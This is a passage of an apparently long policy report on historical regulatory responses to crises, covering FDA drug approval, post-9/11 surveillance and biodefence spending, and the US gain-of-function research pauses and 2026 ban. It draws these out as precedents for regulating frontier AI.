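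A large firm could dislike the paperwork and still profit from the rules. New drugs took 20% of the market in the five years before the law and only 5.5% a decade later, so companies with successful products faced fewer new competitors. The new drugs that did appear also sold better on average.

Thomas's study is the main evidence that approval regulation favours large firms, and people who fear that strict rules would entrench the biggest AI companies can reasonably cite it. But it measures firms' research productivity and sales, not how many firms survived. A small firm whose research became less productive might have closed, merged, or kept making older drugs. The evidence is therefore strong that small firms lost ground, but weaker on how far the number of competitors fell.

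Large firms also get their drugs approved faster. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) examined 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity explained 30–55% of the large firms' advantage, because reviewers had seen many of their applications and knew how carefully they worked. Another part came from being first to treat a disease, when patients press hardest for approval, and together the two explained as much as 70%. The study found no consistent support for political influence as a cause. So even an honest regulator may favour established companies because it knows them better.

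### A market for drugs that people trust

Carpenter thinks economists such as Peltzman overlook a benefit of approval regulation. In *Confidence Games* (2010), he argues that a regulator can help create a market by giving buyers a reason to trust what is on sale. Patients cannot judge a drug for themselves, and doctors depend heavily on what its maker tells them. If nobody can tell good drugs from bad ones, people may avoid new drugs altogether.

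Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) modeled part of this argument mathematically in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*. In the model, a company has a product of uncertain quality. It can submit the product to a regulator at once or first pay for experiments, each of which either succeeds or fails. The regulator approves the product only if its expected quality is high enough.

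Suppose, with invented numbers that fit the model, that the evidence for a product amounts to 4 successes in 10 trials, or 0.40, and the regulator requires at least 0.41. One more success would meet the standard by raising the figure to 5 in 11, or about 0.45. A weaker product with 3 successes in 10 would need two more, for 5 in 12, or just under 0.42. Without a regulator, the company would sell either product immediately and save the cost of the experiments, so a slight disagreement about standards produces information that nobody would otherwise have paid for. That information makes doctors and patients more certain about what they are buying. In the model, they then buy more and switch more readily to better products, even if average quality hardly improves.

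The model has only one company and leaves out many of the costs of regulation. Carpenter and colleagues say that it does not by itself justify creating an FDA in other industries. The evidence from 1962 is also mixed. Peltzman found that initial demand for new drugs fell after the law, the opposite of what the model predicts. Average sales per new drug rose, but this could reflect fewer competitors, higher prices or a decision to develop only drugs with large markets. The benefit to confidence is plausible, but nobody has measured it as well as Grabowski and colleagues measured the cost.

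Carpenter's claim that the FDA changed how companies do research has better support. Before 1962, some companies had begun to use randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment by chance, but the FDA's demands made these trials standard practice. Other countries copied the FDA's system. The agency could insist on so much partly because the public trusted it. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was the most vivid event in building that reputation. A new agency that approved AI models would start without such a reputation.

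*Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a regulator that guards its reputation may also become too cautious. The victims of a harmful drug that the FDA approved can appear before Congress, while the people who would have benefited from a good drug that it delayed usually never find out. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said he could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. But AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which drugs they were waiting for. They protested, and the FDA created faster routes to approval.

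Later failures damaged the trust Kelsey had helped to build. In 2004 it emerged that the FDA had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job ensuring drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

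## September 11 and the growth of surveillance and security

The September 11 attacks differed from the nuclear accidents and thalidomide in that the harm was deliberate and much of the government's response was to build more technology. Hijackers used four airliners as weapons, but hardly anyone wanted to reduce air travel as a result. Americans blamed al-Qaeda, which planned the attacks, and asked why their government had not stopped it. A week after the attacks, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax, a bacterium that causes an often fatal disease. The letters killed five people. Within a few years the federal government had taken over airport security, greatly widened its surveillance of communications and multiplied its spending on defence against biological weapons.

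### Federal security and aid for airlines

Before the attacks, American airlines paid private contractors to screen passengers. In November 2001 Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which hired tens of thousands of screeners within about a year and began checking all luggage for explosives. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003.

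The reinforced cockpit doors probably did more than any other measure to block the hijackers' method, and they cost far less than a national workforce of screeners. But they protect pilots only from people in the cabin. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

The government also paid to keep the airlines in business. Eleven days after the attacks, Congress gave them $5 billion in direct aid and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Insurers had sharply cut their cover against war and terrorism, so the government provided it. Congress also limited the airlines' liability, though it could have treated them as partly at fault because they were responsible for the screening that let the hijackers aboard. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, utilities had to pay for the changes the regulator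 required.

Ito and Lee's *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005) used monthly data from 1986 to 2003 to separate temporary from lasting losses in US air travel demand after the attacks. Demand fell temporarily by more than 30%. A further loss of about 7.4% of earlier demand remained in November 2003, and neither the economy nor the time of year could explain it.

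Passenger numbers fell partly because of fear and partly because the new baggage checks made flying less convenient. The federal takeover of passenger screening made little measurable difference. IATA's *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing by the airlines' trade association, calls the loss of travel permanent and says fares seem to have fallen permanently too. Two years of data are weak evidence of a permanent change. American air travel later grew well beyond its 2001 level, though it might have grown further without the attacks.

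The effect was much smaller worldwide. *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events*, which covers 443 airlines, found that only an event as exceptional as September 11 measurably affected air traffic, and that even then the effect was small for the industry as a whole. The attacks therefore did little to slow aviation, but they changed who provides its security, a role the TSA still holds 25 years later.

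### The Patriot Act and Total Information Awareness

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001. The act made it easier for investigators to obtain business records and to share what they learned with intelligence agencies.

A year earlier, Congress had been moving toward stronger privacy protection. Swire, in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection*, recalls that the Clinton administration supported a bill in the autumn of 2000 to raise the legal standard for police access to e-mail, and that leading Republicans complained it did not protect privacy enough. Swire was the administration's chief counselor for privacy, so he knew the debate well but was also a party to it. Because technology changed very little between that bill and the Patriot Act, the reversal is strong evidence that the attacks changed the law's direction.

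Many of the new powers, in the United States and elsewhere, had been proposed before the attacks. Swartz's *Terrorism takes toll on privacy worldwide* summarises a report by two privacy groups that lists new anti-terrorism laws in ten other countries, from Australia to Sweden. Legislators had rejected many of these measures for years.

The attacks also changed how officials thought about personal data. Agencies had followed a "need to know" principle, which protected secrets and privacy by limiting who could see a record. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, wanted agencies to share information far more widely, so that an analyst could combine scattered records and detect the next plot. According to Swire, companies that sold databases claimed their products could have identified the hijackers in advance if privacy laws had allowed it.

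The most ambitious plan of this kind was Total Information Awareness, a research programme at the Pentagon's agency for advanced technology. Its designers hoped to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in huge collections of records, such as purchases, travel and medical histories. The programme's name alarmed people across the political spectrum, as did its director, John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. Congress responded by stopping its funding in 2003, but much of the research continued in secret. Lawmakers allowed some of the work to go on for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that several of the tools had moved, under new names, to a research office linked to the National Security Agency (NSA).

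### Telephone records

According to *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the NSA began secretly collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001, on presidential orders that were renewed every 30 to 45 days. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of it in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

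Every day, certain telephone companies had to give the NSA records of nearly all their calls. The records included the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst could start a search only from a number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with the first, every number in contact with those, and so on for three steps.

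Three steps from one telephone can reach a large number of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each telephone has been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap. The first step reaches 100 telephones, the second 10,000 and the third 1,000,000. Real contacts overlap, so the true total would be smaller, but one suspicious number could still expose the calls of many people with no connection to terrorism.

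Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that examined the programme after Snowden's leak. The board had access to classified material but could not identify any threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) might have found anyway. The records sometimes gave investigators extra leads on known suspects, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board thought these benefits too small to justify collecting almost everyone's records, and a majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the collection.

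Two of the five members disagreed with some of that analysis, but all five supported ten of the board's twelve recommendations. The finding on results deserves more weight here than the legal argument, because intelligence agencies had every reason to show the board their best cases. Agencies can evidently keep a power they acquired in an emergency for more than a decade without achieving much with it.

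Congress partly reversed course in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The telephone companies kept the records and had to search them when the court approved a specific request. The NSA stopped using this narrower system in 2019, and Section 215 lapsed in 2020. The 2013 disclosure is the obvious cause of the reversal, because the programme had operated for almost twelve years before the public could object to it.

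Another surveillance power has proved harder to give up. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It provided a legal basis for part of the secret surveillance that began after September 11, but only for a few years at a time, so Congress has had to keep renewing it. Agencies also obtain Americans' messages with those foreigners and can search for them without a warrant. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on this collection (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

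ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after attempts at a short extension failed amid opposition from both parties. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Donald Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgages, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The collection continued because the surveillance court approves it for a year at a time, and its latest approval lasts until March 17, 2027, even though the law has expired.

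In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by November 18 Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. One of them is Senator Ron Wyden, who also led the campaign against Total Information Awareness in 2003. He told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

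### The anthrax letters and biodefence

The anthrax letters went to news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001. They disrupted the postal service and closed offices in Congress, so lawmakers experienced this attack first-hand. The table shows the federal biodefence funding that followed, in billions of dollars, as reported in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007).

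| Fiscal year | All federal agencies | Department of Health | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2003 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 2004 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 2008 (requested) | 6.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

Spending almost quadrupled in one year. The 2002 fiscal year began on October 1, 2001, a few days before doctors confirmed the first anthrax case, so the timing of the increase closely matches that of the attacks. The peak in 2005 is partly an accounting effect, because it includes $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines against biological weapons. Without BioShield, spending that year was $7.0 billion.

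The source of the money also changed. The Department of Defense provided more than half of the total in 2001 and would have provided a quarter in 2008, while the health department's share rose from about a quarter to more than three-fifths. The field went from mainly military to mainly civilian, and many more university scientists could work in it. But in 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the government was neglecting ordinary research on disease in favour of a few pathogens that terrorists might use.

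The higher spending lasted. Sell and Watson (2013) put the civilian biodefence budget for 2014 at $6.69 billion, but 88% of this was for programmes that also served other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for epidemics. Only $835 million was for biodefence alone. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be ordinary public health work under a label that was easier to fund. *Avoiding the Plague*, from the defence research institute CSBA, uses a broader count of about $8 billion for 2007 and still finds an inflation-adjusted increase of about 330% since before the attacks.

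Much of the money went into high-containment laboratories, where scientists handle dangerous pathogens in sealed rooms with filtered air. Scientists use laboratories at biosafety level 4, the strictest, to work with agents such as Ebola. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of level-4 laboratories in the United States had grown from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. According to The Scientist, 1,362 laboratories were registered with the government at level 3, one step below, in 2008.

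In 2009 GAO wrote that the expansion began in response to the anthrax attacks. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) instead dates the start to the 1990s, with faster growth after 2001. The later version seems more accurate, because the government was already worried about biological weapons in the 1990s. The attacks made an existing programme much larger, as the spending figures also suggest.

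Each agency decided how much laboratory capacity it wanted and built what its budget allowed, and nobody planned the total. GAO considered this understandable in an emergency, but its 2013 report still found that no one had assessed how many laboratories the country needed and that no single regulator was responsible for safety in all of them.

The risk became harder to ignore in August 2008, when the FBI alleged that one scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute was responsible for the letters. He had killed himself shortly before, so no court tested the allegation. As GAO noted the following year, the case raised concern that other insiders might misuse such laboratories. If the FBI was right, the government had responded to an attack from inside a biodefence laboratory by building many more such laboratories and giving more people access to the same pathogens.

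Investigators recognised early that American laboratories used the anthrax strain, and Congress soon tightened the rules on who could possess dangerous pathogens. But the FBI did not name its suspect until nearly seven years after the attacks, when the new laboratories already had buildings, staff and budgets. If the FBI had accused an army scientist in October 2001, Congress might have restricted biodefence research before expanding it. The later controls on pathogen research followed other events.

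### Why the response was expansion

A defective product gives people a reason to want less of it, or at least to have someone check it first, whereas an attack leads them to ask for more protection, even when the existing defences have just failed. Airliners could have prompted either response. If a design fault had caused the four crashes, regulators would probably have grounded that type of aircraft, and the manufacturer would have paid for the repairs. Because the crashes were deliberate, the government compensated the airlines and hired screeners.

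Emergency measures also last because officials have little to gain by ending them. A politician who cuts a security programme will be blamed if an attack follows, even if the programme would not have prevented it, but will get little credit if nothing happens. FDA officials face similar pressure when they decide whether to approve a drug. The agencies and contractors that receive money from a security programme will also argue for keeping it.

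Oversight developed much more slowly than the surveillance powers it was meant to check. The 9/11 Commission recommended a civil liberties board in 2004, and Congress established it as an independent agency in 2007. Its first full-time chairman, David Medine, did not take office until May 2013, five days before the first stories about Edward Snowden's documents appeared. By then the NSA had been collecting telephone records for more than eleven years.

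These pressures do not make every expansion permanent. Total Information Awareness lost its funding, and the bulk collection of telephone records ended. The powers and budgets that survived tend to have regular users or several purposes. Surveillance supplies foreign intelligence for the president's briefing, and biodefence money also pays for hospital preparation. Misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals could lead governments to similar spending on AI if they thought the technology would help them defend against such misuse.

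### Would digital surveillance have grown anyway?

Some writers argue that the September 11 attacks prevented the United States from adopting a general privacy law when it was closest to doing so, and that this allowed companies such as Google and Facebook to build businesses on personal data.

Americans were worried about privacy before the attacks. In a September 1999 poll about the coming century, 29% named the loss of personal privacy as their first or second concern, a higher share than named terrorism, world war or global warming. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, asked Congress for a law covering commercial websites. Rich, who wrote *After 20 years of debate*, led the work on that recommendation. The law would have required companies to tell people what data they collected, give them a choice about further uses, let them see and correct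 their records, and keep the data reasonably secure. It would also have let the FTC update the rules and fine companies that broke them.

Swire writes that Congress was considering many privacy bills in 2001, and that "enactment seemed a distinct possibility". After the attacks, lawmakers lost interest. Lyon, a Dallas lawyer, recalled in a 2003 speech that a speaker due to discuss privacy bills had changed her whole talk because privacy was "in the icebox". The FTC had been using the threat of a law to persuade companies to adopt voluntary standards, and companies put in much less effort once that threat was gone.

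Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, adds that the government now had a reason to want companies to collect more data. The Constitution restricts what the state can collect about its citizens, but gives much less protection to information that people have left with a company. An agency could therefore learn more by obtaining data from companies than by gathering it directly. These shared interests make her argument plausible, though they do not show that officials held back a privacy law to protect a source of intelligence. She also relies on Swire for the claim that Congress lost interest, so her account is not independent evidence for it.

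The law's prospects before the attacks were weaker than this story suggests. Swire himself says the Clinton administration was not ready to support a general privacy law in 2000, partly because he and his colleagues feared unintended effects on a fast-changing internet. The FTC was divided too, and a dissenting statement it published complained that the report proposed "breathtakingly broad laws" without weighing their costs. Zuboff traces the government's reluctance to regulate to the 1990s, quoting a 1997 White House paper on electronic commerce whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead".

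The change of president in 2001 may also have been enough to stop the bill. The new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the agency's support for legislation on October 4, just over three weeks after the attacks. But his stated reason, according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*, was that a workable law would be too hard to write. eWeek's *Privacy May Suffer in Wake of Attacks* describes him as a free-market advocate whose reluctance surprised few observers, particularly once Congress had turned to security. He might well have taken the same position without the attacks.

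Congress has also had many later opportunities. Swire thinks privacy had become a serious political issue again by the 2006 elections, and the Snowden leaks brought it far more attention in 2013. Yet two decades after the FTC's recommendation, Rich wrote that no general law had followed, so something besides the memory of September 11 must have been blocking it. The delay itself may have made a law harder to pass, because the small industry that would have opposed it in 2001 grew to include some of the largest companies in the world. Zuboff reports that in 2020, 94% of the members of Congress with authority over privacy and competition questions had received money from technology companies or their lobbyists.

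Privacy protection also kept developing after 2001. California's law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches took effect in 2003, and nearly every other state copied it. By 2011, major American corporations had privacy officers, according to an expert quoted in *How 9/11 changed privacy* (Schwartz, 2011).

Europe offers a rough comparison. European governments also expanded state surveillance after the attacks, but they kept the general privacy law they had adopted in 1995 and later strengthened it. So a country could respond to terrorism and still regulate companies, and the United States already lacked a comparable law before 2001. Zuboff cites an estimate that the online advertising industry broadcasts the average American's activity and location 747 times a day, compared with 376 times for the average European. The two markets differ in more than their laws, but even if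 laws explained the whole gap, a European-style law would have halved this tracking and still left a very large industry.

The evidence that the attacks caused the growth of state surveillance is much stronger. In 2000 both parties were discussing tighter limits on access to e-mail, but by the end of 2001 the NSA was collecting telephone records without a court order. Surveillance would probably have grown somewhat without the attacks, because people were doing more on networks that agencies could monitor.

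## Gain-of-function research, paused, resumed and restricted

After the anthrax letters, the United States built many more laboratories for dangerous pathogens. Since 2012, scientists and officials have repeatedly tried to restrict some of the research done in them. No outbreak prompted the first two attempts, the pauses of 2012 and 2014. Both pauses ended, and the rules that replaced them affected very few projects. A much broader restriction began in 2025, after a pandemic that some people blame on such research. It was still in force in late November 2026.

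The two pauses are the closest precedent for the proposed halt to frontier AI, because both stopped work over harm that had not yet happened.

### The bird flu dispute

In late 2011 a dispute broke out over two research groups that had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Some people feared that such a virus could start a deadly human pandemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, defended such studies as a way to judge which natural viruses might cause a pandemic.

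Scientists working on H5N1 agreed to pause their research while the dispute continued. They resumed in January 2013, and in February the US government published new policies for research on certain pathogens, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, call the rules a direct response to the dispute. The rules set new conditions for federal funding of some experiments with H5N1 and 14 other agents.

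The link between the experiments and the pause is unusually clear, because the researchers stopped their own work in response to the dispute. But they stopped for only about a year, and they kept control over when to start again.

### Accidents with other pathogens

Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* traces the next pause to lapses at federal laboratories. In June 2014 an accident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later, FDA employees found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. On October 17 the government announced that it would stop funding certain gain-of-function experiments while it studied their risks and benefits. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives the recent series of laboratory accidents as the reason.

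Neither lapse involved a gain-of-function experiment, and the pause didn't cover anthrax or smallpox. It applied to experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, if scientists could reasonably expect the work to make the virus more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The accidents explain the timing of the pause, but the ferret experiments better explain its scope. Critics had been attacking those experiments for almost three years when laboratory safety became news, so they already had a target. This fits Kingdon's view that an event rarely has much effect by itself.

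The pause was only partial. NIH kept accepting and scoring applications for the research but would not fund it. Officials discussed with each scientist whether the money could go to experiments the pause didn't cover. Scientists could still test natural viruses, unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also make an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security. By the commonly cited count, the pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them.

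During the pause, a federal advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, and the National Academies held two public meetings. The board finished its recommendations in June 2016, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. NIH ended the pause on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them.

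### Four projects

The framework covered experiments that would make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defined such a pathogen as one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. NIH would identify proposals that met the definition and send them to a review group in the health department, which would judge them against eight criteria.

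*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a record kept by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four projects that the group has reviewed. Two concerned the spread of bird flu viruses among mammals. NIH was already funding both when the 2014 pause began, and it moved the money to other work within the same grants. The group accepted both in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and NIH released funding for them in 2019. NIH referred the other two projects to the group in 2019 and 2024, and the group rejected the enhancement work in both. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

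One criterion required scientists to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, had predicted that scientists would always pass this test. He told CIDRAP that if the question was whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only a dangerous experiment could answer it with certainty. He thought such answers were not very useful, because every natural strain is different. The group did find that the two projects it approved had no equally good alternative, but it turned down the enhancement work in the other two, so approval was not automatic.

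Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that the group let almost all of its projects proceed without modification, but the official record contradicts this. His stronger argument is that NIH paid for gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China even during the 2014 pause, and that the group never reviewed those experiments after 2017. NIH officials have denied that the work met the government's definition.

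The review group could judge only the projects it was sent, and the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether it needed review. The total of four could mean that scientists avoided proposing such experiments, that few experiments met a narrow definition, or that officials failed to refer some that did.

Scientists and officials may disagree even after an experiment is over. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) recounts that NIH rebuked Boston University that year for not seeking permission for an experiment that altered the COVID-19 virus. Headlines described a deadly new strain, although the altered virus was less lethal than the original.

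### After COVID-19

COVID-19 brought the issue to much wider public attention. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. The White House tightened the rules in May 2024. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that had manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19.

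The 2024 policy had support from both sides. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but wanted the government to tell the public more about the research it reviewed. Scientists who had warned against impeding useful virus research were also largely optimistic. One of them, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

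The compromise did not last. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that defined "dangerous" gain-of-function research more broadly, ended funding for it in countries such as China, and required agencies to suspend existing projects until a new policy was ready. Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy.

The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, so the pandemic alone doesn't explain its timing. An election had brought in officials who had asserted that gain-of-function research created the virus, including the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. They could act on that belief even though the virus's origin was unsettled. COVID-19 probably made a broad restriction politically possible, but the change of government had more influence on its timing and scope.

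### Forty suspended projects

In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 projects, and the list drew wide criticism. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous epidemic. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards of all kinds for possible suspension in a letter. Some of the suspended projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

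Supporters of a ban thought the list was too narrow, because it included almost no research on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that the NIH staff responsible for virology had "nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. He said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list.

NIH partly confirmed that its staff had narrowed the list. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might meet the definition, then "inappropriately" judged for themselves which ones did. The agency's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The people who interpreted the order changed what it stopped, whether the staff were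 protecting research they favoured, as Ebright believes, or applying the expertise that the definition seemed to call for.

The order required a permanent policy by September 2, 2025, and the White House missed the deadline by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH before it let him go that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He told Britschgi the arguments he knew of were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process for national security reasons.

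### The ban of July 2026

The U.S. government released its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 28. Earlier rules had relied on lists of pathogens or on the idea of a potential pandemic, but the new policy can apply to any biological agent, including those that harm only crops or livestock. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it escape immunity and bringing back an extinct agent. In NIH's *Announcement* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

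A separate category covers research that only might produce one of these outcomes. The government can fund it if a new independent body first reviews it and the scientists have a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous. The body should normally give its advice within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it. Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the certifications that say they do not.

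The boundary between the two categories is unclear. Suppose experts put the chance of a dangerous outcome at 10%. That is more than trivial, so the research needs at least a review. If 10% is also "substantial", the government can't fund the research at all, but the policy gives no figure for "substantial". A footnote adds that medical benefits should count against the possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's opening statement that nobody should do such research in any circumstance.

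The ban had apparently not taken full effect in November 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected implementation date, since agencies had 120 days to issue guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list included other NIH notices from that month, so it was not simply out of date. The policy's deadlines are also inconsistent, because another passage gives agencies 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027.

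According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects flagged in 2025 stay paused during the delay, until the agency's guidance and the review body are both in place. Some scientists have therefore been waiting since July 2025 to find out whether their research is banned.

### What a funding rule reaches

Under a funding rule, the government refuses to pay for an experiment but does not make it illegal. It can also threaten an institution that breaks the conditions with the loss of money for its other projects. The table shows how the 2026 policy treats different kinds of research.

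| Research | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded and "dangerous" by definition | No funding |
| Federally funded and possibly dangerous | Funding only after independent review |
| Federally funded, in a country of concern | No funding for any life sciences research |
| Federally funded and a possible threat, in another country with weak oversight | Funding only after an assessment of the risk |
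| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life sciences money | The institution must report dangerous or possibly dangerous work every year |
| Privately funded, at an institution with no such money | The government encourages similar precautions |
| Purely computational | Allowed unless it involves a country or organisation of concern |

The government has some influence over privately funded research at universities because an institution that fails to report as required can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years. A university with large federal grants therefore has good reason to watch a small privately funded project, while a company that takes no federal money has much less to lose. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law, and a group of officials will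 explore options for dealing with private work.

The government can also influence private firms through their customers. Under NIH guidance issued in November 2026, federally funded scientists will have to buy laboratory-made DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. A supplier can ignore the policy, but it would lose those customers.

Outside the United States, the 2026 policy controls only American money. It can stop NIH from funding an experiment in China, but the Chinese government could still fund it. In 2025, Ebright feared that officials would restrict only foreign work, which he called a "tragic error" because an accident in an American laboratory could be just as deadly. The policy ended up covering both foreign and domestic work.

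Frontier AI companies mostly train their models with private money, so a pause in federal research funding would hardly slow them. The policy also allows researchers to use software to design new biological agents, and its restrictions apply only when a proposal includes making or modifying one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

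### The dispute over the ban

ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight but argues that the policy's broad definitions and heavy penalties will stop research the country needs to fight infectious disease. It also objects that the policy now labels as "dangerous" some work that scientists have done under strict safety rules. Gronvall goes further, saying she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which summarizes a report in *Science*.

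Her most practical objection appears in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report. Scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict the result, yet the policy asks them to say beforehand whether it might be dangerous. If a result is unexpectedly dangerous, they must stop at once and tell the government within 24 hours. Even an honest failure to recognise the danger can bring the five-year penalty. A cautious university might therefore discourage research that the policy allows.

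Supporters of the ban reply that the benefits of such research are too small to justify the risk of a pandemic. When the president signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said that gain-of-function work does not protect people from pandemics and could start one by accident. He also argues that independent review will stop funding agencies from reviewing their own work, which addresses a weakness of the 2017 framework. The policy explicitly permits the development of medical products and defences against biological weapons, and the review body exists partly to resolve unclear cases. A list of known pathogens would miss any danger that nobody had thought to add.

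The case for a ban is strongest for experiments that could make a pandemic virus spread more easily, because one escape could kill people worldwide. It is much weaker for research on tuberculosis and antibodies, and the suspended projects show that officials may apply a broad definition to such work. Lipsitch's view deserves particular weight because he wants stricter controls. He says the policy could end up anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies carry it out.

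### What the pauses changed

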